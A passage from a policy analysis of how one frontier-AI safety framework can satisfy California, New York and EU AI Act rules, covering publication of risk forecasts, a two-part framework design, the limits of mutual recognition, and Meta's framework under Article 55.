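Publication would usually be the biggest change. A company may have written candidly for the AI Office because it expected confidentiality. For instance, it might have forecast a 40% chance that its next model will help novices make biological weapons by June 2027. Neither state requires a forecast, so the company could remove this one when adapting the European text for its American framework. If it kept the forecast, it would have to publish it or find a lawful reason to redact it.

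One framework can therefore satisfy all three regimes, but the most practical version would probably have two parts. The first would cover the ten American items in enough detail for New York. The second would contain the additional EU material, such as forecasts, manipulation tiers and the Code's four responsibilities. The company would publish the first part and give both to the AI Office. This avoids writing everything twice and keeps most of the EU promises out of reach of American enforcement.

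The disadvantage is that Americans would again see only the less demanding part. A company that wanted public trust could publish everything except genuine secrets and accept that California might enforce all of it. OpenAI's document is an attempt at a shared public text, but its passages on outside assessment, internal use and governance look too brief for New York.

### Recognition between the regimes

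None of the three regimes accepts compliance with another in place of its own framework. A company that complies in California still has to meet New York's requirement for detail. A company whose framework the AI Office accepts may still not have described internal use properly for either state.

The American statutes allow equivalent federal rules to replace state requirements only for incident reporting. If a federal agency adopted a suitable reporting rule, California could let a developer follow it instead of reporting incidents separately to the state. The same clause would not let the developer replace its published framework with a federal one, which would require a change in state law or a federal statute that overrode it.

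A company can still use work done for one regime as evidence in another. It might cite the Code under item 1 as a source of best practice, or show the AI Office tests that it ran for an American transparency report. But if it writes in its Californian framework that it "follows the EU Code", it might make the Code's commitments enforceable in California, as it might with a technical standard.

The AI Act's option of showing compliance by alternative adequate means may come closest to recognition for a company that has not signed the Code. Meta could offer its own framework as part of its evidence, and the Commission would have to judge it against Article 55. The framework would be a useful start because it includes named officers, risk assessments and regular reports. But Meta currently focuses on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, so the Commission would probably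 ask how it handles manipulation and other systemic risks.
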